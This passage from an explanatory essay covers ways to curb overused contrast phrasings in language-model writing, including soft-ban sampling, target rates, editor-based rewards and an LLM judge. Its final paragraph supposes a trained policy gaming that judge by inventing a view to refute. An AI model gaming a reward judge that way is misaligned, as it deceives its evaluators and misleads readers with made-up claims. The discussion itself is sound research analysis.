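Paech and colleagues address this with a soft ban, setting $s$ below 1. Suppose someone asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" is on the list. In their worked example, the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.0005. With $s$ at 0.2, the probability of "tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still the highest. The sampler discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so it removes "mural" and keeps "tapestry".

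A contrast rarely gets this protection. A soft ban keeps a phrase when the model has almost no alternative, but a sentence can nearly always do without a contrast, even one that would help the reader. Suppose a person asks "Did I underbake it?" and the reply begins "This is". The next word could be "not", which would start a useful contrast and has a probability of 0.6, or "a", as in "a normal change in the starch", which has a probability of 0.2. The same soft ban lowers "not" to 0.006, and the sampler discards it because that is less than a tenth of 0.2.

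Boggia argues that the goal should be the human rate for each genre. This target is better than zero, and it guards against an instruction that fixes speeches but makes informal answers even plainer. But a target rate doesn't specify which contrasts to keep. If developers cut contrasts at random until the Chinese models matched the human rate, about 54% of the remaining contrasts would still be unneeded or defective, compared with 36% of those written by humans.

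A model may also replace one form with another. When GPT-6 Sol revised its research papers, it used "rather than" less often but "X, not Y" more often. Zamaraeva and colleagues, who ran the experiment, caution that it usually didn't swap one for the other within a sentence. The model mostly dropped contrasts in some places and added them in others. Nobody had told it to avoid "rather than", so the experiment didn't test a ban, but it shows that one phrase can become less common while the broader habit continues. A test of a ban should therefore count all forms of contrast.

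### Rewarding edits or checking need

A more selective reward could come from editors. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu's *Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?* (2025) explores edits as a way to reduce the idiosyncrasies of AI writing. If an editor deletes "underscoring its importance to the town" and leaves the rest of the paragraph alone, anyone comparing the two versions is judging that clause. In an ordinary comparison between two long answers, the clause would hardly affect the result.

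Edits could lead to the same overcorrection as Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, though. If editors only ever delete trailing clauses, the version with the clause always loses, and a reward model may learn to penalize even useful clauses. The training data would also need clauses that editors deliberately kept, each paired with a version that lacks it. Editors probably also differ in taste, as the two "rather than" readers did, so a reward based on one editor would mostly teach that editor's dislikes.

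Another option is to reward a phrase only when the context calls for it. An LLM judge could apply Peng and colleagues' decision tree to each contrast, as Claude did in their study, and subtract points for the ones that fail.

Suppose a judge classified 77% of contrasts correctly, the rate at which Peng and colleagues' two annotators agreed, and the policy dropped every contrast the judge rejected. Out of 100 contrasts, the policy would keep about 35 of the 46 useful ones and about 12 of the 54 others, raising the useful share from 46% to about 74%.

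Peng and colleagues did not train a model on such a reward. A policy trained on it could learn to get an empty contrast past the judge by first inventing a view for it to reject. Adding "Many bakers think of staling as a single event" would make "Staling is not an event but a process" seem to answer a view that people hold. The tree's first check covers views wrongly attributed to people, but to apply it here the judge would need the information that bakers don't think this.
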